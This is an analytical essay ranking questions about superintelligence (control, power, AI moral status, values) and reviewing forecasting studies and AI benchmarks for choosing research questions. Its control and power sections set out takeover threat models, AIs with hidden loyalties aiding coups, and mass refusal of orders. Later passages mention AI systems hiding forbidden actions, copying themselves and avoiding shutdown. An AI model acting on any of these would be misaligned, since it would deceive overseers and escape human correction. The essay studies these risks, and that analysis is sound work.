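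The biggest weakness of the values question is that it is hard to answer. Philosophers have worked on it for over two thousand years, and some of the obstacles are logical. In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every theory of population ethics implies at least one conclusion that most people find very hard to accept. More research can help people decide which of these conclusions to accept, but no theory will avoid them all.

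This can make a much smaller question better to work on. Suppose a complete theory of value would be worth 1,000 units to people making a decision in 2035, but a research project has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one that they accept by then. The project's expected value is 0.1 units. Finding out whether AI advisers change their moral advice to please the user might be worth only 20 units, but if that project has a 10% chance of producing an answer that people act on, its expected value is 2 units. If the first project's chance were 1 in 100, its expected value would be 10 units and it would be the better choice. Anyone who hopes that AI will soon be good at philosophy may find that figure more realistic.

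## Questions about control, power and the moral status of AI

The case for putting control first is that a superintelligence could take charge if it doesn't do what people intend. People then couldn't act on what they had concluded about ethics, government or the rights of machines, even if they had a complete theory of value.

### Will a superintelligence do what people intend?

Many researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

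A good reason to keep control of AI is that people who have it can still fix their other mistakes. A country that passes a cruel law on digital minds can repeal it if its machines obey the repeal, but nobody can repeal laws after an AI takeover. This is a better argument than the claim that losing control could ruin everything, because failure on other issues can do that too. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might.

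The question is still open partly because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic said the same month that it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated this in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

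Alignment may not be enough for control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid well for ten years, using plans that no engineer can follow. The engineers can still reject the next plan, but they can't judge it and no longer know how to run the grid themselves. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

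A company that knew how to keep control of its AI might still struggle to do so if its rivals didn't take the same precautions. In September, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone, because they don't think they can safely slow down alone.

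The best objection to putting control first is that even if we succeed, the outcome still depends on who controls AI and what they want. For example, an AI that does exactly what a poultry company asks will help it fit more hens into a shed. Developers can easily collect examples of good emails and working code, but not of a just society, so they have good commercial reasons to train AIs to do tasks the way users want. If they succeed completely, users will get much more of what they already want, including things they are wrong to want.

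### Who decides what AI does?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel starts with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. If the designation stood, contractors such as Amazon and Google would have to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

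Patel thinks the department could reasonably have switched to another supplier, because an army can't depend on one that may cut it off. As an example, he imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to switch off Starlink in any war that Congress hasn't authorised. But he objects to the government's threat to destroy a private company for refusing its terms.

Patel also worries about what a government could do with AI that never refuses. American law already permits some kinds of mass surveillance, but no agency has had enough staff to watch everyone. The country has about 100 million CCTV cameras. An AI that looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would process about 3 million frames per camera a year, and he puts the total cost at about $30 billion. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, the cost will be $300 million two years later.

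The question Patel calls "maybe the most important" is who or what AIs should be aligned with, and when they should defer to the user, the company, the law or their own morality. This is narrower than whether governments should regulate AI, which takes up much of the essay. It also differs from his later question of who gets to write the document that shapes an AI's character. Someone could answer that AIs should obey the law without knowing who should write the rules for cases the law doesn't cover.

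Each of Patel's four answers leaves the decision to someone else. An AI that defers to the law needs someone to interpret the law, and the US National Security Agency once interpreted a power to collect "relevant" records as permission to collect every phone record in the country. An AI that defers to its maker is vulnerable to anyone who can pressure the maker. An AI that follows its own morality is following one shaped by the people who trained it.

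Patel still sees a case for giving AIs a conscience. In 1989, East German border guards refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it. An AI that always obeyed would have shot the people at the wall and reported the warning.

But Petrov was one officer among many, and another might have decided differently. If an army runs on copies of one model, they may all refuse the same order at once. That could stop a massacre, or it could leave a country defenceless because of a single error in training. Letting AIs refuse orders gives them much less power than letting them rule, but if nearly every soldier and official is an AI, a general refusal could bring down a government.

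Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) makes the best case for putting this question first. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If superintelligent labour becomes over 99% of the economy, the board could turn into something like a world government. It might give the power back, but that would be its own decision. So whoever answers Patel's question for the first superintelligence may also decide who answers it for all later ones.

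The danger could begin before then. Forethought describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power: AIs could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, they could have loyalties that nobody can detect, or the group could have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Possible precautions include training AIs to refuse to help with coups and buying military AI from several suppliers so that no single company can corrupt all of it.

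### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. They argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control would similarly be irrational or even unethical once AI is better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases."

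Rivals rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He said the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. On AI governing society, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said automating more tasks would save many lives, but he would consider limits where it destroys jobs too quickly or lets AI improve faster than people can control. He accused rival executives of repeating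 slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by the report. A follow-up in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) repeated that the belief is common inside Anthropic, according to people familiar with company discussions.

Each side has a point. Mills wrote only that these employees would surrender "some decision-making power", and attributed the fear of forfeiting free will to critics, but the headline used the phrase "surrendering human free will". The Straits Times reports that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. That is true of his remark about life-critical cases, but he did defend his remark that democracies may one day need autonomous weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let anyone use its current models for them.

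It is hard to tell how many people in the industry want to hand control to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but thinks it much better than everyone dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the industry agree that a handover is inevitable, not that it is good. This difference matters because someone who thinks a handover is inevitable but doesn't want one might help prevent it if they saw a way.

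The comparison with driving works for decisions that people can reverse and whose results they can measure. Almost everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, and a city can ban a self-driving car that performs badly. Governments have to choose between aims that people disagree about, so no statistic like the accident rate could show that an AI governs well. People might also be unable to dismiss an AI that commands the police.

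Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is therefore useful, but it may not hold for long. According to Mills, Amodei once described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if someone calls it a task. Small tasks can also amount to governing when there are enough of them. If a minister approves every recommendation from an AI because the last hundred turned out well, the AI is making policy without voters' approval.

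Critics also doubt that the companies have an alternative to handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that most of them know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak would use AI to monitor AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, but this would require limiting the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such machines at all. Amodei told CBS that he favours some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, which could still leave that first decision to the companies.

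The dispute also suggests the best objection to putting the power question first, which is that there is already broad agreement on the answer. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that humans should stay in charge, and few people want one man to command a robot army, so proving this view right would change very little. Enforcing it is harder when a government wants obedient machines, a company wants to win, or an AI has stopped obeying. More detailed questions are still open, such as whether an AI should carry out an order that may be illegal before a court has ruled on it.

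People also disagree about how much power one group could gain. Patel expects many competing companies at every stage of the supply chain, so he would let each write its own rules for its AIs and let users choose between them. He concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies, it should not be a private company.

### Do AI systems have interests that count morally?

Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. Nearly all the world's workers would then be property, even though they might have interests that count morally.

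A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a vending machine wrongs the machine's owner. Many philosophers think a being must be able to feel pleasure or pain to have moral status, while others think having goals of its own could be enough. This disagreement matters for AI because an AI might have goals without feeling anything.

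The case for putting this question first is that its answer determines whose interests count. Without knowing that, people can't add up the well-being in a future or say whether power is fairly shared. The answer also affects how bad an AI takeover would be, since a universe of thriving digital minds would be very different from one of machines that feel nothing.

The stakes could be very large because there could be so many digital minds. A human population usually takes decades to double, but a company can double the number of AIs it runs by buying more chips. Suppose there are 10 billion people and 1 trillion AIs, with a 10% chance that each AI's interests matter as much as a person's. In expectation, the AIs then count for as much as 100 billion people. If the 10% chance were instead that each AI matters a hundredth as much as a person, they would still count for as much as 1 billion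 people. But nobody knows whether 10% is reasonable, or how to count the minds, since a model talking to a million users at once could be a million minds, one mind or none.

Both kinds of error are harmful. If people wrongly deny that AIs have moral status, they could create more suffering than all human suffering combined, and companies that profit from it would have a reason not to look for it. People who wrongly grant AIs moral status might hesitate to shut down dangerous systems, and might give up medical research to spare machines that feel nothing. In the worst case, humanity might gladly let digital successors replace it, leaving nobody to enjoy the future.

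Minimum protection can avoid much of this. Suppose a society has three options, with results in arbitrary units:

| | AIs have interests | AIs have none | Expected value at a 10% chance of interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −100 | 0 | −10 |
| Minimum rules, such as a ban on cruelty | −20 | −1 | −2.9 |
| Full rights, including a right not to be shut down | −10 | −50 | −46 |

Full rights still lose 10 units when the AIs have interests, because people can't easily stop the dangerous ones. With these figures, minimum rules are best whenever the chance that AIs have interests is between about 1% and 83%. Having minimum rules as an option also makes it less valuable to find out whether AIs have interests. At a 10% chance, finding out would be worth 9 units if the only options were no protection and full rights, but it is worth only 1.9 units when minimum rules are available.

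The best objection to putting moral status first is that people can act fairly well for now without an answer. That objection works less well for rights that are expensive or hard to withdraw. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives every AI a vote. A company that runs 101 million copies of a loyal AI could then win every election. That would be a disaster even if each copy had interests. Children have moral status and can't vote, so people can accept that AIs matter morally without giving them political power.

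Forethought discusses giving AIs a right to good treatment and a right to own themselves, so that companies would have to pay them for their work. These rights could benefit the AIs, give them less reason to seize power, and slow AI development. But countries that adopted such rules would fall behind those that didn't, and checking compliance would be very difficult. An AI with savings and a legal defence against being switched off would also be harder to stop if it turned against people.

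Nobody yet knows which rights AIs should have, so Forethought suggests making early decisions explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications project, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date might work less well for AI rights, because people may not be able to take rights back from AIs that have already gained property and influence. Changing the law later also can't undo any suffering caused by denying AIs rights.

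### How the five questions compare

The ratings are rough judgements, and those for values and meaning are the same as before.

| | Control: will AI do what people intend? | Power: who decides what AI does? | Moral status: do AIs' interests count? | Values: what is valuable? | Meaning: what makes life worthwhile without necessary work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Moderate: failure settles who is in charge, success doesn't | Moderate: it determines who answers the others | Moderate: it determines whose interests to include | High | Low |
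| Stakes | Very high | Very high | Very high if digital minds are numerous | Very high on fussy views, lower on easygoing ones | Moderate, but high if one answer binds everyone |
| Decision relevance | High: it bears on whether to build superintelligence | High for detailed rules, low for the broad principle | High for costly rights, low for minimum rules | High where moral views conflict | High for each person, low for most public decisions |
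| Persistence | Very high after a takeover | Very high if AI enforces the result | High if early rights or property rules last | Potentially very high | Low while people can change their minds |
| Urgency | Very high | High | Moderate: minimum rules soon, a full answer later | Low for a full theory, high for how AI handles disagreement | Low, except for irreversible changes to minds |
| Answerability | Moderate: engineers can test current models, but not yet a superintelligence | Moderate: people can design good rules, but may fail to enforce them | Low: there is no agreed test | Low | Moderate |

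Some of these rankings hold on almost any reasonable view. The meaning question comes last on stakes, persistence and urgency, unless someone imposes a single way of life on everyone. Control is more urgent than a full theory of value or consciousness, because people can manage for a while with provisional ethics, but if provisional control of a superintelligence fails, they may be unable to regain it. Delaying superintelligence would give people more time to work on all five questions. The questions about values and moral status are the hardest to answer, and this would change mainly if AI became good at philosophy and people had reason to trust it.

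Whether control or power comes first is much less certain. In 2023, according to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called control of the industry by a few companies the "number two problem", behind the existential risks from the technology. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people keep control and, if they do, a 50% chance that they share power well. The chance that both go well is then 40%. Guaranteeing control would raise it to 50%, while guaranteeing that people share power well would raise it to 80%. If the chance of sharing power well were 90% instead, the chance that both go well would be 72%. Guaranteeing control would then raise it to 90%, while guaranteeing that people share power well would raise it only to 80%. The order therefore depends on which is more likely to fail and on how much anyone can do about it.

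Patel forecasts many competing companies, which would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but more companies would have to keep their AIs under control. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of causing an AI takeover, ten developers would create a risk of about 18%.

How high the question of AI moral status ranks depends on whether machines can have interests. Someone who is certain that only living things can feel would see no risk of mistreating machines. They should still care what other people believe, because a society that wrongly gave machines votes and property could lose a great deal.

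The fussier the correct moral view is, the more values matter compared with control, because more of the potential gain comes from what people do with their control.

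## How researchers have compared questions in practice

Ratings such as "high" and "moderate" depend on who gives them. A few research teams have instead tried to measure how much the answer to a question would change people's beliefs, and some have tested whether AI can find good questions by itself.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the risk and then named plausible events that would change the estimate a lot.

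The researchers drew each person's answers as a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome. In their example, a woman has a 10% chance of catching an infection. Learning that she is vaccinated lowers her chance to 5%, and learning that she has also been exposed multiplies that by 3.5, to 17.5%.

The team then wrote 75 forecasting questions with exact rules for deciding the answers. One is whether AI systems will take basic freedoms away from many people by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, they freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

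Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions to help the team choose a small set, then about 20 minutes on each question in that set. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, so a difference that large would be unlikely if the two groups were equal). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

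The table gives the five best questions from the interviews and the two best popular ones.

| Question | From | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take basic freedoms away from many people by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning pass a set level by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
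| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at great expense, by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will pathogens that could cause extinction be feasible by 2030? | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment? | Popular | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a strict Turing test by 2029? | Popular | 0.27% |

### What the percentages measure

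Learning the answer to the best question in the study would remove, on average, about 6% of people's uncertainty about whether AI will cause extinction. For the best question that resolves by 2030, the figure is less than 4%.

The calculation uses entropy, the same measure of uncertainty in bits that van Rooij applies to questions. For an event with probability x, it is:

H(x) = x × log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) × log₂(1/(1 − x))

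Let p be someone's present estimate of the risk, and q the probability that the answer to the question is yes. Let p₁ be the estimate after a yes and p₀ the estimate after a no. Then:

Share removed = [H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p)

The Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and Rosenberg worked, gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She considers a question that has a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.811 bits before she learns the answer and 0.769 bits on average afterward, a reduction of about 5%.

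Dividing by H(p), a person's initial uncertainty, makes it possible to compare people who start with very different estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% has 0.081 bits of uncertainty to remove. If a yes has a 20% chance and would raise his estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%, learning the answer would remove about 9% of his uncertainty on average. In bits, though, he would learn less than a fifth as much as the worried person.

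A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping anyone decide. Suppose a government will ban a type of AI if it thinks the risk is above 10%, and its current estimate is 25%. Answering one question would move that estimate to either 12% or 90%. That would remove about 36% of the uncertainty, but the government would ban the AI either way. Answering the worried person's question would remove only 5% of the uncertainty, but a yes would bring the estimate below 10% and change the decision. The table's best question has a more practical drawback, because it would be too late to act once AI had caused large-scale deaths.

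The finding that interviews produce better questions also rests on an uneven comparison. The superforecasters who rated the final set had already helped to choose it with their quick scores, whereas the researchers chose the popular questions by counting users. Forecasting sites don't try to find the questions that are most informative about extinction. So the study supports interviewing experts to find questions about extinction, but the factor of nine probably overstates the advantage of a typical interview question.

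The rankings are also fragile. Only four to six experts rated each of the 2030 questions. The question about basic freedoms came first partly because one person gave it a very high score, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. A question about whether AI systems will buy things autonomously had done badly in the quick round, but the experts ranked it second after the researchers included it at random as a check.

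### Can one question settle a large disagreement?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their views on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

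The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Some of that change had little to do with the project. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4's release.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that an AI has dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two participants the Institute used as a typical pair gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

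The Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, since they would already disagree less if they did. That doesn't follow. Suppose A gives a crux a 95% chance of being true and B gives it 5%. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it is true and 0.1% if it isn't. Their present estimates are:

A: 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 23.8%

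B: 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.3%

They are 22.4 points apart, almost as far as the real pair. Learning the answer to the crux would remove the whole gap, but they haven't already moved closer because they disagree just as strongly about what that answer will be.

A single crux like the one in this example can explain a large gap between two people's risk estimates only if they are confident of opposite answers, which may be uncommon among people who have spent weeks discussing the same evidence. When two people agree on what each answer would imply, the gap between their estimates is the difference in their confidence about the crux multiplied by the difference the crux makes to the risk. If A gave the crux a 60% probability and B gave it 40%, their estimates would be only 5 points apart.

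A large gap can also come from several moderate disagreements. The Institute names four: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Suppose catastrophe requires the bad answer on all four. Someone who gives each bad answer a 70% chance, assuming the others are bad too, puts the risk at 24%, while someone who gives each a 20% chance puts it at 0.16%. If they learned that one of the bad answers was right, their estimates would rise to 34% and 0.8%, and the gap between them would widen in percentage points. If they learned that any one of the answers was good, both would put the risk at zero.

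The project also looked mainly at questions that resolve by 2030, and the two groups differ more about what happens afterwards. Both thought it very likely that AI will surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the Institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. A question about what happens between 2045 and 2100 might therefore close much more of the gap between the groups, but its answer isn't available yet.

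Other attempts at persuasion have also had mixed results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier and larger tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. This suggests that such collaborations sometimes work, though the figures rely on participants' own accounts.

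The adversarial collaboration, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, relies, like the interview study, on what people say they would believe after an event that hasn't happened yet. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theory does. Incidents like those Lindsey described, in which AI systems attacked real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, offer an early chance to see whether the sceptics predicted their own reactions correctly. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking such predictions more systematically as their questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also describes a plan to use the organisation's 2030 questions to study whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the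 long run.

### Questions that AI proposes

*CruxBench*, the test by Dai and colleagues, avoids this reliance on self-prediction by measuring price changes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each of 293 Polymarket questions, an AI model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within 30 days. Another AI determined when and how the crux resolved, and the researchers compared the question's average price in the 24 hours before the resolution with its average in the 24 hours after.

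Some researchers score a crux by how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy of a forecast, without dividing by the starting entropy, H(p). Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance, and the answer to a crux is equally likely to move that to 60% or 40%. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.971 bits in either case, so the crux scores 0.029 bits.

In real markets the two possible moves are rarely symmetrical, and researchers can see only the one that happens. So Dai and colleagues score the move from the old price p to the new price r with a different formula:

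r × log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This measure also gives 0.029 for a move from 50% to 60%. It can differ from the fall in entropy for a single crux, but the two agree on average over both possible answers if market prices are good estimates of the probabilities.

| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent to a move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| A random time in the same period | 0.007 | 55% |
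| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | 57% |
| The best time, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |

Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. No forecaster could match the hindsight score, because some large price moves come from surprises, but the models scored far enough below it to leave a lot of room for improvement. Dai and colleagues also found that giving other AI forecasters the answers to Claude's cruxes reduced their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

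The models' scores also rose with a general index of AI capability. The correlation was strong, at 0.90, but it comes from only eight models, whose scores are uncertain enough to overlap. Dai and colleagues could test only models whose training ended before the events in question, which ruled out the newest ones. Stronger models have come out since, and they should do better if the relationship holds. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes one that asks users focused questions when the answer could change the result, though that isn't a test of forecasting.

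Small differences in wording can matter as much as the subject. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one Polymarket question was whether anyone would return any of the jewels by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two people. DeepSeek-V3.1's question required both an arrest and formal charges. The charges came four days later, after most of the price change had happened, and the question scored 0.002 bits.

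That also shows a weakness of the method. A price may move because of unrelated news on the same day, and the method can then wrongly credit the crux with the change. A month of price changes on Polymarket is also weak evidence of whether an AI can find questions that matter for centuries.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing a research project takes broader judgement than predicting which news will move a market. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. An AI wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

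At first, people agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked and when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgements people felt strongly about. The final test uses 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

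With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different problems. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same problem, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

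The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would be more useful. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which seems short for judging a project that could take a year. The commenter noted that Fable 5 also did very little thinking and couldn't search the web.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026, rather than relying on individual opinions. The models were fairly good at identifying the tasks and methods a field would take up, but rarely proposed the specific approaches it used. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This makes it less likely that the models had found good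 ideas that people missed, although experts can also undervalue unfamiliar work.

### Lists by experts, and problems that are hard to explain

Most people who want a list of important questions write one from what they have read and ask colleagues to comment, rather than running an experiment. Michael Aird compiled *Crucial questions for longtermists* for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation. The list is aimed at people who put great weight on the long-run future. He looked for questions on which longtermists disagree in ways that affect their plans, questions whose answers some of them think would change their plans, and questions that some of them seem not to have noticed.

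Aird's list breaks large questions into smaller ones. For example, "How high is the existential risk from nuclear weapons?" leads to "How likely is nuclear war?" and eventually to whether attackers would aim at weapons or cities. He doesn't rank the questions, so the list is more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which to fill first.

The list also leaves out questions on which practically all longtermists agree, which would be a mistake if their shared answer is false. It mostly sets moral questions aside because it takes longtermism for granted. The absence of "What is valuable?" therefore reflects how Aird chose the questions and is no evidence of how much that question matters.

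Any method that asks people to write down their questions favours questions that are easy to explain. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that this bias is dangerous. Company leaders and policymakers can easily understand a *legible* problem, so they are unlikely to release an AI until the problem seems solved. They may release an AI without noticing that an *illegible* problem, which is obscure or hard to grasp, is still open. Solving legible problems can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

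Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it solves the one safety problem its leaders understand, which should happen in 2032. Other safety researchers expect to solve a more obscure problem in 2030. If half of them switch to the problem the leaders understand, the company may solve it in 2029, while the obscure problem takes until 2033. The switch would then lead the company to release the AI four years too early.

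The argument depends on leaders waiting until they have solved the problems they know about. If competition leads them to release an AI before then, solving a well-known problem makes that AI safer and may not bring its release forward. Wei Dai suggests trying to make obscure problems easier to understand, which is useful in either case because it lets more people work on them. This suggestion is also a reason to keep some questions on a list even when few people can yet say exactly what would answer them.

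The interview study shows how much meaning a question can lose when someone makes it exact. One expert mentioned the arrival of advanced AI that can plan and is strategically aware, as Carlsmith had defined it. The question writers turned this into whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed. Another question measures progress in alignment research partly by whether certain organisations win prizes at major AI conferences. Both questions are easy to settle, but a system could have the abilities without convincing Carlsmith, and a prize-winning paper may do little to make AI safe.

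### Questions that never resolve

The main limit of the forecasting methods is that they only work for questions whose answers will be known by a set date, and the question of what is truly valuable has no such date. The methods also need a final outcome that someone can check, such as extinction by 2100, but no agreed test could show in 2100 whether humanity had achieved most of what was possible.

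Scoring questions by how much their answers would change estimates of extinction risk gives questions about values low scores, regardless of their importance. For example, a proof that only pleasure and pain matter would change hardly anyone's estimate, so it would score close to zero, even though it could change what people do with billions of galaxies if humanity survived.

Researchers could ask instead whether most philosophers will accept some moral view in a survey in 2040. The survey would settle that question by a known date, but it would measure what philosophers believe, and they could all be wrong. The result might still be informative. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind by people the groups trust would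 suggest surprising new evidence. A change of mind about ethics is harder to interpret, because people also adopt moral views that have become fashionable or convenient.

Researchers can also study a moral disagreement before it is resolved. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This sorting can show whether two people disagree about what AI will do or about what would be good. It doesn't measure how much would change if one of them were right, so it can't rank the questions.

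### Who should choose the questions?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should keep choosing the questions even if AI becomes better than people at finding important ones. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI might know human values perfectly and could represent the public better than scientists and funders do now.

Their reason is that people partly form their values by deliberating about them. An AI that could predict an election's result with certainty still couldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from citizens discussing and voting. In the same way, a community that lets AI choose its research priorities skips the discussion in which it decides what it cares about. Heidari and Mohseni add that people need a way to check AI systems without relying on them. That reason would weaken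 if someone could prove the AI was reliable and aligned, but the argument about self-government would remain.

They also warn that if every researcher asks the same AI what to study, fewer subjects will get attention. AI assistance already tends to make people's ideas more alike. *IdeaTaste* suggests this may not last, because its models could draw on literature as varied as the research community's. Heidari and Mohseni accept that better systems might deliberately vary their approaches.

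The comparison with elections works best for choices about goals. Whether to spend public money on understanding digital minds or on preventing coups is a political choice, because it depends on whose interests people want to protect. Choosing between two ways of testing an AI for deception is mostly technical, and a vote would add little. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate many routine choices, as long as people set the standards and can reject what the AI proposes. They also admit human choices can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests.

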